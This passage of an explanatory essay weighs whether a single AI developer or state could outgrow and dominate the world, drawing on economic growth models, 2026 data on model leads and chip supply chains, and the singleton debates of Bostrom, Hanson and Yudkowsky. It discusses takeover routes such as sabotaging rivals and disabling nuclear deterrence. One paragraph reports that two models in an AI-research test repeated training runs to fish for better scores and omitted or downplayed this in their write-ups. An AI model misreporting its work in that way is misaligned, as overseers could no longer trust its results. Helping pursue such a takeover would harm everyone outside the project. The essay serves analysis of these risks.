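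An enormous economy also doesn't automatically give a country control over others. Sam Winter-Levy, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, put this objection to Davidson after the analysis appeared. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's and 1,000 times the size of North Korea's, yet the United States can't dictate to either, because both could retaliate with nuclear weapons. Davidson agreed that this was an oversight, but replied that such a large economic lead would bring a technological lead, which at some point would probably let the leader disable its rivals' nuclear weapons.

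That reply is plausible, but it costs the argument part of its appeal, since disarming a nuclear power is hardly peaceful. In the Forethought episode on space, Parrack expects the United States to develop the ability to break nuclear deterrence from space but refrain from using it. In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?* (2026), Davidson and Will MacAskill discuss the suggestion that producing twice as much as a rival could amount to a 30-year technological lead, enough for military dominance. The think tank CNAS (2026) stresses that a state with AGI would still have to turn it into wealth and influence, and could fail to do so.

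### One company and 400 trillion dollars

In an appendix, Davidson considers whether one company could outgrow the rest of the world. He thinks it unlikely but surprisingly plausible. The company would first gain a monopoly on the best AI. It might be the first to automate AI research, then use its lead to buy most of the world's AI chips, lobby for helpful regulations or sabotage its rivals. Since AI would by then do far more mental work than people, the company would control nearly all such work in the world.

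A company with superintelligent AI would still need machines, buildings and vehicles. Davidson puts the world's productive physical capital at about $400 trillion. Even a company spending $1 trillion a year, more than the US government spends on physical capital, could not buy enough to overtake everyone else. It would have to buy some equipment, use that to build more, and finish before another company had equally good AI.

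Davidson supposes that the company starts with $1 trillion of capital and has nine months left. If its capital doubles every month, it ends with $512 trillion, more than the rest of the world has. But he estimates that capital would double only about once a year just after AGI. At that rate, the company would have about $1.7 trillion after nine months, and would need more than eight and a half years to match the rest of the world's $400 trillion, even if nobody else built anything in the meantime.

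Davidson later added a note correcting his starting point, after a reader asked why he had used the doubling time at the arrival of AGI when AI would keep improving for some time afterwards. He agreed that the important moment was the end of the software intelligence explosion, the period when AI rapidly improves its own algorithms. Rivals would catch up in software soon after it ended, so the company would need to have overtaken them in physical capital by then. The company would have smarter AI than he had assumed, and more time for experiments with robots.

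In the discussion that followed, the most plausible version Davidson described had a lead of about six months, $250 billion of capital and robots that double in number in a month at first, then faster. If every doubling took a month, the company would have only $16 trillion after six months. To pass $400 trillion in that time, each doubling would have to take about 13 percent less time than the one before. Davidson said he would still bet against the company, though less confidently than before.

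### Kokotajlo's case for the company

Kokotajlo thought a company with a six-month lead might well succeed. In 2019 he had argued that leaks and spying would stay at human speed, and he now expected the same of reverse engineering. If AI made one country's progress a hundred times faster, foreign engineers would still need months or years to take a new product apart, work out how it was made and build their own. The product would be obsolete by then. Like Bostrom, he expected leaks to become rarer once AIs had replaced the people who knew the secrets.

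Davidson replied that AI should speed up copying at least as much as invention, since a copier starts with more clues. This is right if both sides have good AI, but Kokotajlo was imagining that only the leader did, and Davidson conceded much of the point for that case. If the software explosion was as fast as in *AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo helped to write, a six-month lead would give the leader roughly a million times as much effective computing power, which counts improvements in algorithms as well as hardware. A German firm using Chinese AI that was six months behind might then be too slow to copy American products. But if two American projects were level, competition between them could give the German firm access to AI almost as good as their own.

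Trade is essential to Kokotajlo's scenario. The company sells software, medicines, films and advice to the whole world, but doesn't share its best AI and industrial technology. It uses the income to buy raw materials and labour for a robot economy that can eventually sustain itself. Once this economy is larger than everyone else's, the company no longer needs money. This answers Hanson's argument that isolated groups lose to connected ones, because the company stays connected for as long as it benefits.

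Davidson's best reply was that the suppliers would have bargaining power. A firm that was the only maker of some essential machine could ask for a large share of the profits, or wait six months and work with the runner-up. Kokotajlo answered that a superintelligence could steal the firm's data, buy the firm, bribe its staff or make an offer to its suppliers. Davidson doubted that theft would be enough, because such firms keep much of their knowledge offline or in people's heads, and even a far more efficient newcomer would need months to rebuild their factories. He conceded that the suppliers would lose most of their bargaining power if the leader could sabotage every rival for years, because they would have nobody else to wait for.

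On both accounts, the company's chances therefore depend on how long it is the only one with superintelligence and how quickly its machines can multiply. Kokotajlo gave a chance of more than 5 percent but less than half that superintelligences would design and build microscopic robots within three months. The company would then hardly need the suppliers, but this is much the same step that Yudkowsky could not describe in detail in 2008.

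### How quickly industry could copy itself

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) considers how fast machines could build more machines by looking at the return on buying a robot. A robot that replaces a $50,000-a-year worker might earn its owner $250,000 a year if it can work longer and better. With returns like that, the number of robots could double within months, even if owners bought new ones using only the earnings from existing ones. The article also mentions duckweed, a floating plant that can double its mass in less than 48 hours. Duckweed shows that physics permits rapid self-copying from simple materials, but nobody knows how to make a factory do the same.

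Damon Binder, of the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, used more detailed data. In the first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), he took the US government's tables of what nearly 400 industries buy from one another, added the equipment that each needs, and asked how fast the whole system could expand if machines did all the work. The mathematician John von Neumann had worked out how to calculate this maximum rate. For an economy with a single product, it is

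*g* = (1 − *a* − *d*) / *c*

where *a* is the output used up to make one unit, *d* is the output that replaces worn-out equipment, and *c* is the equipment needed to make one unit a year. If *a* is 0.5, *d* is 0.1 and *c* is 0.5, then *g* is 0.8 a year and output doubles in about ten months. Binder's calculation does the same for all the industries at once. The table gives his results for plants that run around the clock with realistic breaks for maintenance. Each row adds one more cost to those above it.

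| What the calculation includes | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour, everything reinvested | 0.85 | 10 months |
| Robots and computers to replace workers | 0.79 | 11 months |
| Costlier mining and energy | 0.70 | 12 months |
| Delays in building and delivery | 0.59 | 14 months |
| Some output consumed by people | 0.32 | 26 months |

Robots add little to the cost because a $30,000 robot that replaces $30-an-hour human labour day and night pays for itself in six weeks. Binder assumes no new technology apart from the automation. In the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, he lets factories drop their offices and driver's cabs, use cheaper equipment that wears out sooner, and go back to older methods that needed more workers but fewer machines. These changes cut the doubling time to four to eight months.

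Delays then become the main obstacle, as the delay in getting chips was for Good's machine. If equipment produces new equipment at a rate *r*, but each new piece takes a time *τ* to install, the growth rate settles at the value *g* that satisfies *g* = *re*^(−*gτ*). With *r* = 2 a year and a delay of six months, *g* is about 1.13 a year. Doubling *r* to 4 raises *g* only to about 1.7.

These are rates for an economy that already has the right mix of industries. Today's economy has too many shops and offices and too few machine tools. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) estimates that after AGI, total output would take several years to double for the first time, and electricity generation would double in about four years and again in another two. A company with a lead of six or nine months would lose most of it before the rapid phase began. *The Industrial Explosion*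 (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025) describes an earlier boost, in which AI directs human workers and raises physical output about tenfold. It expects industry to speed up later and more slowly than AI software, because robots take longer than programs to build and improve.

Binder's figures suggest that a country could also outgrow a rival without superexponential growth, by reinvesting more of its output. If two equal countries could each grow at 0.8 a year by reinvesting everything, but one reinvests only half, the other will have about twice its output after two years. A country that started with a quarter of world output and kept that advantage over everyone else would pass half in less than three years and reach 99 percent in about fourteen. A head start has a similar effect. Binder notes that when output doubles every year, a two-year lead means four times the production. Rivals could also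 reinvest more, and he expects competition to push countries and companies to do so. If they all reinvested the same fraction, their shares of world output would stop changing.

His method treats the economy as closed, with no exports, and estimates how fast a complete industrial system, including mines, steelworks and chip factories, could copy itself. It doesn't show that any one country or company has such a system, or how long it would take to build the missing parts.

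### Why most economists expect far less

Most economists do not expect this. Between October 2025 and February 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute and its co-authors surveyed 69 leading economists, 52 AI experts, 38 highly accurate forecasters and 401 members of the public. According to *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), the median respondent in every group expected substantial progress in AI by 2030, but expected the US economy to grow only 2.5 percent a year. Even in a scenario where AI surpasses people at many mental and physical tasks, the experts forecast annual growth of around 4 percent, which would double output in about 18 years.

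This is less of a contradiction than it seems, because surpassing people at many tasks isn't the same as doing all of them, and 2030 would be too soon for most of the growth Binder describes even if AGI arrived tomorrow. Binder argues that forecasting slow growth amounts to forecasting that full automation won't happen. He may be right, but his calculation can't show that full automation will happen. When Vasco Grilo reposted Moorhouse (2026), *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, an interview with Binder, he similarly complained that Binder had shown an industrial explosion to be possible but had said very little about how likely it was. Davidson's 2021 report for Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) had called explosive growth by 2100 "plausible but far from certain".

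Physical work is one reason to doubt that full automation will come soon. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) gives an example in which a physical task needs ten million times as much computing power to automate as a mental one. If computing power grows by about 22 percent a year, machines take over the mental task after 11.5 years and the physical task after 92. These numbers are illustrative, and changing them changes the result considerably. If computing power doubled every year, machines would take over the physical task after only about 27 years.

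Production is also only as fast as its slowest essential step. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, call such steps "weak links" and argue that they limit explosive growth. They find that improvements in machines account for much of past productivity growth, so automation brings large gains by moving work from slowly improving people to rapidly improving machines. But as long as people still do some of the necessary tasks, output can't grow without limit, however good the machines become.

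Binder replies that the limit may be very far off. If people still had to do one task in twenty, everyone displaced from the other tasks could move to it, and production could grow twentyfold before workers ran short. At one doubling a year, that would take a little over four years, and he expects someone to have automated the remaining tasks by then. This argument holds only if the displaced workers can do the remaining tasks. A cashier can probably learn to load a truck, but not to adjust the optics of a chip-making machine quickly enough to prevent a shortage.

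Weak links are an even bigger problem for a country or company that wants to outgrow everyone else, because it needs every essential step on its own side. The world economy can grow twentyfold while specialists in three or four countries handle the last unautomated tasks. A leader that has cut itself off from those specialists has to train its own, automate the tasks first, or pay whatever the specialists ask.

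## 2025 and 2026: how large the leads are and what the leaders still buy

No AI developer has yet tried to do without the specialists it relies on, so nobody knows how one would fare. But by December 2026 there was evidence about how far ahead the leading company was, how much of its research its models could do on their own, and what it would lose if its suppliers stopped delivering.

### The distance between the leading models

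The research group Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Claude Fable 5.2, which the American company Anthropic released on 9 November 2026, scored 174. The previous high was 169, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, as Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart report in *The Epoch Brief* (2026). According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so a five-point lead equals a little over four months of progress at that rate. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that by 17 November, eight days after Fable 5.2's release, OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied with it.

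The scores are also uncertain by almost as much as the gap. An earlier analysis, Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, had given GPT-6 Astra 166, three points less than it had by November. The order also changes with the subject. Lee found GPT-6 Astra set a record in mathematics but trailed Anthropic's Fable 5.1 in software. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, tested newer models on 206 tasks from eleven fields, including chip design, biology and law. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall but did badly at software engineering. So no developer led even its nearest rival across anything like Bostrom's full set of superpowers.

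No company has kept first place for long, either. In Epoch's data, it changed hands five times between March 2025 and June 2026. Google held it twice, for 16 days and for 23 days, and OpenAI's longest stretch in that period was about seven months.

Companies that publish their models' weights, most of them Chinese, are a little further behind. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts their average lag at about three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026, and at six to seven months for hacking skills in October 2026. Britain's AI Security Institute found a lag in hacking skills of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025, according to the newsletter Import AI (2026).

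These figures depend on how the lag is measured and which tests are used. Epoch AI equates a four-month lag with a gap of eight points, which would take nearly seven months to close at 14 points a year. *How far behind are open models* found that open models were four to six months behind on public tests but eight to ten months behind on private ones.

Even the longest of these lags gives a leader little time as the only one with a new ability. Software companies often publish a security fix before it reaches their users, and an attacker can work backwards from the fix to the flaw. This used to require either a lot of an expert's time or special access to one of the best models. Bogaart and colleagues report that GLM 5.3, a model anyone can download, did it for six versions of the Firefox browser at about $1,000 each.

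### Models that outsiders have not seen

The index covers only models that outsiders can test, and a developer may have a better one that it hasn't released. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations in April 2026, two months before it put a model of the same class on general sale. If the public models of two companies tie, but the first company releases its models six months after finishing them and the second after two, the first is four months ahead.

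On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) jointly announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They told the US government and are hurrying to move their own systems to newer standards by the first half of 2027. Since both made such discoveries "in recent months", neither is likely to be far ahead of the other in this field. But they are withholding their methods and the exact dates, so one company alone may have known about a weakness for weeks or longer.

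A lead of a few weeks could matter with an ability like this. In Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model, the first AI wins if its attack takes less time than its lead plus the rival's defence. Replacing cryptography takes months. With a one-month lead and a six-month defence, any attack that takes less than seven months succeeds. The two companies say the weaknesses are not an immediate threat to the public, and reading someone's messages is far from disabling every rival. Still, a lead that looks trivial on a general index could be decisive in one field if the defence there is slow enough.

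When Davidson and Kokotajlo discussed one company outgrowing the world, they had in mind a lead of about six months, or seven points at the present pace. To favour a single dominant producer, the lead would have to last through rivals' next releases and widen as progress sped up, since six months of exclusive access are worth much more when research is fast. Fable 5.2's five-point lead lasted about a week.

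### How much AI research AI can do

A small lead could grow quickly if the leader's models did its research for it. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, tested whether they can. Epoch asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to develop a new training method that would beat a strong existing one, and gave each model 3,000 hours of AI chip time. The models had to come up with the ideas, program them, run the experiments and decide what to try next. They had no internet access and had never seen the paper on Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a method human researchers had recently published in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes.

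Sol's method achieved 35 percent of SDPO's gain on a generous reading. But it made training much slower, and when Owen and Bye allowed for that, the figure fell to 15 percent. Sol also seems to have copied its method from older ones. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

Both models repeated almost identical training runs until chance produced a better score. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left its own repeats out of its write-up. Someone therefore has to check every result, which uses up some of the time the models save. Newer models that had probably learned about SDPO in training still fell short of it, as did Fable 5 when given the paper, so the models evidently had trouble carrying out ideas as well as coming up with them.

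The comparison is harsh in that SDPO is a success that somebody chose to publish, and most human researchers with the same budget and a single attempt would probably not have matched it either. The comparison also covers only one task, but other tests support the same conclusion. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* argues from two case studies that agents make progress mainly where success is easy to verify. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, gave models some of Epoch's own work, such as graphic design and planning research projects. The best two scored 65 percent on average. In November neither Fable 5.2 nor GPT-6.2 Astra met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

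AI already speeds up research directed by people. Linford reported in *The Century Report* (2026), a daily newsletter, that Anthropic says Claude wrote over 90 percent of its new code. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in Import AI in May 2026 that the vast majority of people he met at the leading labs now programmed entirely through AI. In a pilot experiment described in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), METR, an organisation that tests AI abilities, gave people eight hours to make a training script run faster. It randomly assigned them to use either Fable 5 or Opus 4.6, a model four months older. People using Fable 5 needed only about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others did in eight.

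None of these figures measures how much faster a whole laboratory works. If programming takes 40 percent of a researcher's time and AI now does nine tenths of it instantly, 64 percent of the old work remains, so by Amdahl's law research goes about 1.6 times as fast. To find out what remains, Epoch AI has listed more than sixty tasks that make up AI research and rated each from 0 to 5 for how far current models automate it. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, conclude that these abilities are also getting harder to measure.

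Progress in mathematics has been far more dramatic. A research system running on an unreleased Anthropic model proved a 2008 conjecture about quantum computing in just three days, according to Linford's *Quantum proof marks a threshold as Anthropic's pace doubles*.

One likely reason that models that can do this still fail to invent a training method is that a program can check a proof line by line, whereas testing a training method takes hours of costly experiments with noisy results. In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) argues that AI gets good at what it can practise, but that for most work no record of the practice exists, and a laboratory can't simulate it because the results depend on what customers and opponents actually do. On this view, automated researchers in a closed data centre would keep improving on their own tests but do worse than expected at everything else.

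If Reed is right, a would-be dominant producer needs to learn from the rest of the economy, a dependence Hanson did not list in 1999. Reed's argument is weakest in fields where a machine can check its own answers, which include mathematics, much programming and some kinds of hacking. Skill in those few fields might be enough for an attack, but it would not be enough to run a steelworks.

Epoch's index does not yet show a feedback loop taking off. The best score rose by 6 points a year before reasoning models arrived in late 2024 and has risen by 14 a year since, roughly in a straight line. Over the same period, the computing capacity added worldwide each quarter grew about 2.5-fold a year, so developers were putting in much more to get the same yearly gain. Fable 5.2 scored about six points above the line, at the upper edge of the range Epoch had predicted, but Bogaart and colleagues caution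 that it is only one data point. Thorstad also complains that nobody has a proper unit of intelligence, so a straight line on this index might be a curve on a better one.

The evidence for an explosion would be stronger if agents matched human methods in most of a long series of tests like Owen and Bye's, and if an index rose faster while growth in computing power did not speed up. Evidence for a single dominant producer would require one developer's agents to score near 100 percent while its rivals' stayed near 15 percent, the highest honest score in October 2026.

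### The suppliers of one chip

A developer that had such agents would still need chips to run them on, and it could not make even one by itself. Even Google's TPU, an AI chip that Google designs for its own use, depends on other companies. Google designs it with Broadcom, another American company, which shipped roughly 800,000 of the chips in its third financial quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Most of the other production steps take place abroad.

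Making a chip begins with a lithography machine the size of a bus, which prints the circuit onto silicon. A laser hits drops of molten tin about 50,000 times a second, and the tin gives off extreme ultraviolet light. Mirrors polished almost to the width of an atom direct this light, in the pattern of the circuit, onto a silicon wafer with a light-sensitive coating. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, sells these machines, and it buys parts from about 5,000 suppliers. TSMC in Taiwan uses the machines to build up the chip layer by layer, which takes around three months, and then joins the chip to stacks of fast memory from South Korea. Other firms mount the finished chips in servers and ship them to a data centre.

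| What the chip needs | Main supplier | Who could replace it in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme ultraviolet lithography machine | ASML, Netherlands | Nobody |
| Mirrors for that machine | Carl Zeiss SMT, Germany | Nobody |
| Light-sensitive coating | JSR, Tokyo Ohka Kogyo and others, Japan | Very few firms outside Japan |
| Production and packaging | TSMC, mostly in Taiwan | Samsung and Intel, at much lower volume |
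| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix and Samsung, South Korea | Micron, United States |

Money alone would not be enough to replace the suppliers in the first two rows within a few years, because much of the expertise at ASML and Zeiss consists of their staff's own knowledge and manual skill. Davidson made this point about such suppliers.

Export controls cut China off from part of this chain by keeping out ASML's most advanced machines, so Chinese manufacturers use older equipment. Epoch estimates that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, one of China's largest, has 7 percent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Since 2022, about 72 percent of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China. Yet the best Chinese models are only months behind, presumably because ideas cross borders more easily than lithography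 machines. The chip shortage has limited the number of copies China can run much more than the quality of its models.

Davidson thought a country would need half of world output before it could outgrow the rest of the world. The United States has well over half of the chips, but that is not the same as half of output. Competing companies also own those chips, and nearly all of them relied on suppliers in the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea.

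An embargo would quickly set a developer back, even though the chips it already had would keep working. If total capacity grows 2.5-fold a year, about 60 percent of it is always less than a year old. A developer that received no new chips for a year would end up with about 40 percent of the capacity of a rival that started out equal and received its usual share.

### Electricity, money and customers

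A data centre needs constant power. A developer can avoid waiting for a grid connection by burning gas on site, but three companies, GE Vernova, Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries, make most of the world's large gas turbines. Local voters can also refuse to allow data centres. Linford reports in *AI data center limits pass as voters reshape the buildout* (2026) that Americans passed about 38 of 44 proposed limits on data centres in November 2026, by unofficial counts. Goldman Sachs warned that temporary bans could affect 45 percent of planned US capacity.

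Building data centres also takes a lot of money, some of it from investors. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), the largest cloud companies' capital spending has quadrupled since OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. Investors can change their minds quickly. The Nasdaq 100 index of large American companies lost about $1.8 trillion in value after the votes on data centres.

Revenue from customers helps pay for the leaders' computing. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) put its annualized revenue in August at more than $65 billion. They also judge that the open models GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the tasks that produced this revenue.

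This makes it expensive to "go quiet", as Kokotajlo imagined in 2019. If Anthropic stopped selling its best models, customers could switch to OpenAI the same day, or to a somewhat weaker open model for less money, and Anthropic would soon have trouble paying for its chips. In Kokotajlo's later version, the company sells medicines, films and advice instead of its best AI, but no developer yet earns much that way.

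Higher spending could still concentrate the industry. Epoch estimates that Anthropic's spending on computing is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. If two companies started with equal budgets and grew at these rates, the faster-growing one would spend twice as much as the other after about two years and five months. It would also buy twice as much from the same suppliers.

### Robots

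Physical work is another gap, because a self-sufficient producer would need machines that can mine, build and repair. Small error rates add up over a long job. If one failed step spoils a repair, a robot that succeeds at 60 percent of steps would finish about 8 percent of five-step repairs.

A robot that succeeded at 95 percent of its steps would finish about 77 percent of five-step repairs but only about 36 percent of twenty-step repairs. A factory can arrange its work so that a failed step does little harm, but the producer still needs people to deal with the failures unless other robots can.

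The best measure of a developer's dependence would be how long it could keep adding chips, power and machines after all outside deliveries stopped. A future dominant producer would need to keep going for at least several years, long enough to build its own replacements for the firms in the table. At the end of 2026, any developer would have stopped growing once it had installed the chips already in its warehouses. Raising the share of work it did for itself from half to 99 percent would not change this much, for the reason Yudkowsky gave in 2008: the remaining 1 percent might be something essential, such as a lithography machine.

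### The June 2026 withdrawal

A developer also depends on its government. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Two days later Andy Jassy, the head of Amazon, raised concerns with the White House that users could get around the model's safeguards, as Cai and Haslett report in *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours* (2026). Amazon invests in Anthropic and rents it computers. A person familiar with the discussions said Amazon was responding to a request from the administration. Officials then tried for about a day to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily.

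On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to shut off Fable 5 and its companion model, Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models off for everyone (Cody, *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold*, 2026). Brian Egan, a former legal adviser to the State Department, called the controls "unprecedented" in *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026). The department lifted them on 30 June (Miller, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, 2026). By then Anthropic had agreed to additional safeguards, and the models returned on 1 July.

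With one letter, a government department took the two most advanced models of Anthropic, a leading developer, off the market for nineteen days. Cody argues that the government could not keep this up while comparable models were available elsewhere. If that is right, having rivals protected Anthropic, because banning one of several similar products achieves little. A company with the only superintelligence would have no such protection, and its government would have much more reason to shut it down or, as Bostrom expected, to take it over.

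The order also had a gap that matters for an intelligence explosion. It covered only foreign nationals, so American employees could have kept using the models for research inside the company. A government worried about a runaway project would have to control the computers as well as customers' access to the models. It could probably do so in 2026, since data centres are large, easy to find and use a lot of electricity. Anthropic did not test this and obeyed the order within about a day.

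## Whether a singleton should be sought or prevented

Anthropic obeyed the June 2026 order because the US government was stronger than the company. Nobody would be stronger than a singleton, so people who disliked it might never be able to replace it. Whether people should want a singleton depends on how dangerous a divided world is, how likely a singleton is to go wrong, and how anyone would create one.

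### Bostrom's balance

Bostrom set out the main considerations in 2005. A singleton could end arms races, which are expensive even when no war follows and could cause extinction if the weapons are powerful enough. It could prevent a ruinous race to colonise space. It could also stop one state, elite or individual from gaining superintelligence or advanced nanotechnology and using it to harm everyone else or take enormous resources. Bostrom concedes that whoever gained such power might form a singleton, so this last point is an argument for creating a fairer one first.

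His last argument for a singleton is that evolution doesn't reliably produce lives worth living. Suppose some digital minds spend all their income on making copies of themselves and increase by 10 percent a year, while others spend a tenth of theirs on leisure and increase by 9 percent. If the two groups start out equal in size, those who enjoy leisure will be about 1 percent of the population after 500 years. A singleton could change this, for example by taxing copies.

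The main argument against a singleton is that if it goes bad, the whole civilisation does too. If every government has a 10 percent chance of being bad, about 20 of 200 equal states will be bad at any time, and a singleton has a 10 percent chance of being bad for everyone. On average the same number of people suffer in both cases, but the 20 bad states have 180 better neighbours. Their people can emigrate, foreign technology and ideas can reach them, and other states can overtake them or intervene. A bad singleton would face none of this pressure. A singleton might also last for ever, which would help only if it was good.

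Bostrom suggests that a good singleton could keep a variety of societies within its borders to reduce this danger, although it would still decide which ones to allow. Another disadvantage is that some kinds of singleton would need extra bureaucracy. A group that tried to impose one by force on opponents who still had significant power could start a terrible war. Bostrom adds that trying to prevent a singleton could sometimes have disadvantages and risks too.

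### Burning the cosmic commons

The argument about space comes from a model in Hanson's *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998). Colonists travel in "seeds" to "oases" such as stars, build up resources there and send out more seeds. Whoever reaches an empty oasis first keeps it, because it is hard to see how anyone could enforce property rights against settlers moving at a large fraction of the speed of light. Colonies may want different things, but after many generations the ones at the frontier will be descended from those that moved outward as fast as they could sustain, whatever the original settlers valued.

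In the model, a colony grows for a time *s* and then launches seeds that travel a distance *x* at speed *v*, so one generation takes about *s* + *x*/*v*. Frontier colonists choose *s*, *x* and *v* to maximize their average speed, provided that at least one of their seeds survives. Suppose only one seed in 1,000 survives a trip of 10 light years at half the speed of light, and a colony that starts with one seed's worth of resources doubles them every 10 years. It can launch 1,000 seeds after about 100 years, and the trip takes 20 years, so it advances 10 light years every 120 years. A colony that spends half its resources on good lives for its members needs one more doubling, so it advances 10 light years every 130 years. After 12,000 years it is 77 light years behind, and others have already taken the stars ahead of it.

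Nearly all the seeds die on the way, so colonists gain a lot by making them tougher. According to Hanson, a trillion plain seeds are worth only as much as a million that can penetrate twice as far, or a thousand that can penetrate twice as far again. He compares the process to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks mostly untouched.

Bostrom's claim that the race would "burn up our cosmic commons" is stronger than Hanson's model supports. Hanson was partly trying to explain why astronomers see so much unused starlight and matter if aliens have already passed this way. In his model, colonists leave these resources alone because using them takes too long. The greater loss is that the people left behind don't build lasting civilisations, because they still want to catch up with the frontier.

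That depends on values changing over many generations. But *Space races*, a later paper on settling the universe quickly, points out that if seeds can travel very long distances, there are few generations, and competition has less opportunity to shape the colonists. The blog Reflective Disequilibrium (2012) compares pure expanders, whom it calls Locusts, with Eudaimonians, who fill star systems with happy people. In the example above, the Locusts are about 8 percent faster. The Eudaimonians could reduce this advantage further by sending out their seeds first and building good lives afterwards with the slower resources, provided their descendants still wanted to.

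Hanson's model also leaves out coordination among colonies. Ten years later, in *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (2008), he argued that the outcome depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era. A singleton would be one way to coordinate. An agreement on who owns which stars might be enough, if they could enforce it over interstellar distances.

### Yudkowsky, Hanson and total war

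In their 2008 debate, Hanson and Yudkowsky also disagreed about whether to fear a singleton. Yudkowsky found the future without one "obviously abhorrent". He argued that if many agents can each attack any of the others, they will waste vast resources on defence and deterrence, and that without a central system of property rights they will race to burn the cosmic commons. He also worried that someone who owned a well-defended star system could create an enormous number of conscious minds there and torture them, and nobody could rescue them.

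Yudkowsky thought that any satisfactory future needed some stable global rules, whether or not a singleton enforced them. As a fallback, in case no AI could improve itself fast enough to take over, he suggested that human minds copied into computers could set up a kind of constitutional operating system for the world, controlled by majority vote.

Readers of Yudkowsky's post *Singletons Rule OK* raised good objections. One feared absolute power of any kind, because people would fight to control it and a tyrant would eventually succeed. Yudkowsky replied that humans tend to be corrupted by power, but an AI's designers need not build that tendency into it. He admitted, though, that trusting the designers was not simple. Another reader suggested that a hundred neighbours armed with giant lasers could force a torturer to stop. Yudkowsky asked how they would know what was going on inside the torturer's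 star system. The reader answered that a healthy society could roughly check what its members used their resources for. If so, people could prevent such horrors by inspecting one another, without a single ruler.

A reader who sided with Yudkowsky argued that uncertainty about morality favours a singleton, because a singleton could later dissolve itself, while nobody could recall a wave of colonists. That is an advantage if the singleton is willing to step down. But a singleton that had locked in the wrong values and could suppress every challenge would be as hard to reverse as the colonization.

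Hanson was concerned about how anyone would reach a singleton. In *Total Tech Wars*, a post on Overcoming Bias, he described a total war as one in which each side believes the other will accept only complete victory. Each side therefore refuses to cooperate, tolerates little dissent or luxury, and puts everything into growing and fighting. Such a war exists as soon as any substantial group believes it does, and it may involve no shooting until the end. Hanson thought people were too ready to see new technologies this way, and pointed to the many wasteful projects governments had started because their region supposedly had to win some race.

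Hanson told Yudkowsky that announcing a plan to build an AI that would take over the world sounded like a declaration of total war on everyone else. Yudkowsky answered that he had not stabbed anyone and that he cooperated with the world every time he went to the supermarket. He thought one project would get the option of taking over because of how the technology worked, not because anyone was hostile. Hanson replied that a man who announces he is going to step on an ant can get badly hurt if he has underestimated the ant.

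Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed less than this suggests. Hanson agreed that people might well want a singleton if they could choose the kind, and said he might join Yudkowsky's coalition if he shared Yudkowsky's assumptions about AI. As in their argument about technology landscapes, Hanson's warning matters most when a lead gives a project some advantage but not an overwhelming one. A reader of Hanson's post pointed out that a project with an overwhelming advantage might use it regardless of what anyone else believed.

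### A vulnerable world

Bostrom strengthened the case for global control in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), which compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nuclear bombs are grey because they need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make. If a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass had been enough to make a bomb, anyone could have destroyed a city.

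The hypothesis is that at some level of technology, devastation becomes extremely likely unless the world improves preventive policing, global governance, or both. Policing would need to stop almost every individual or small group from doing something highly illegal, and governance would need to make states cooperate even when their security is at stake. By devastation, Bostrom means a disaster at least as bad as killing 15 percent of the world's people or cutting world output by more than half for over a decade.

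Punishment can't deter everyone. If one person in a million would destroy a city even if it meant dying, the world today has about 8,000 such people. Bostrom imagines a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, AI watches for suspicious behaviour, and officers review what it finds. He calculates that the system would take less than 1 percent of world output if its cost fell to about $140 per person a year.

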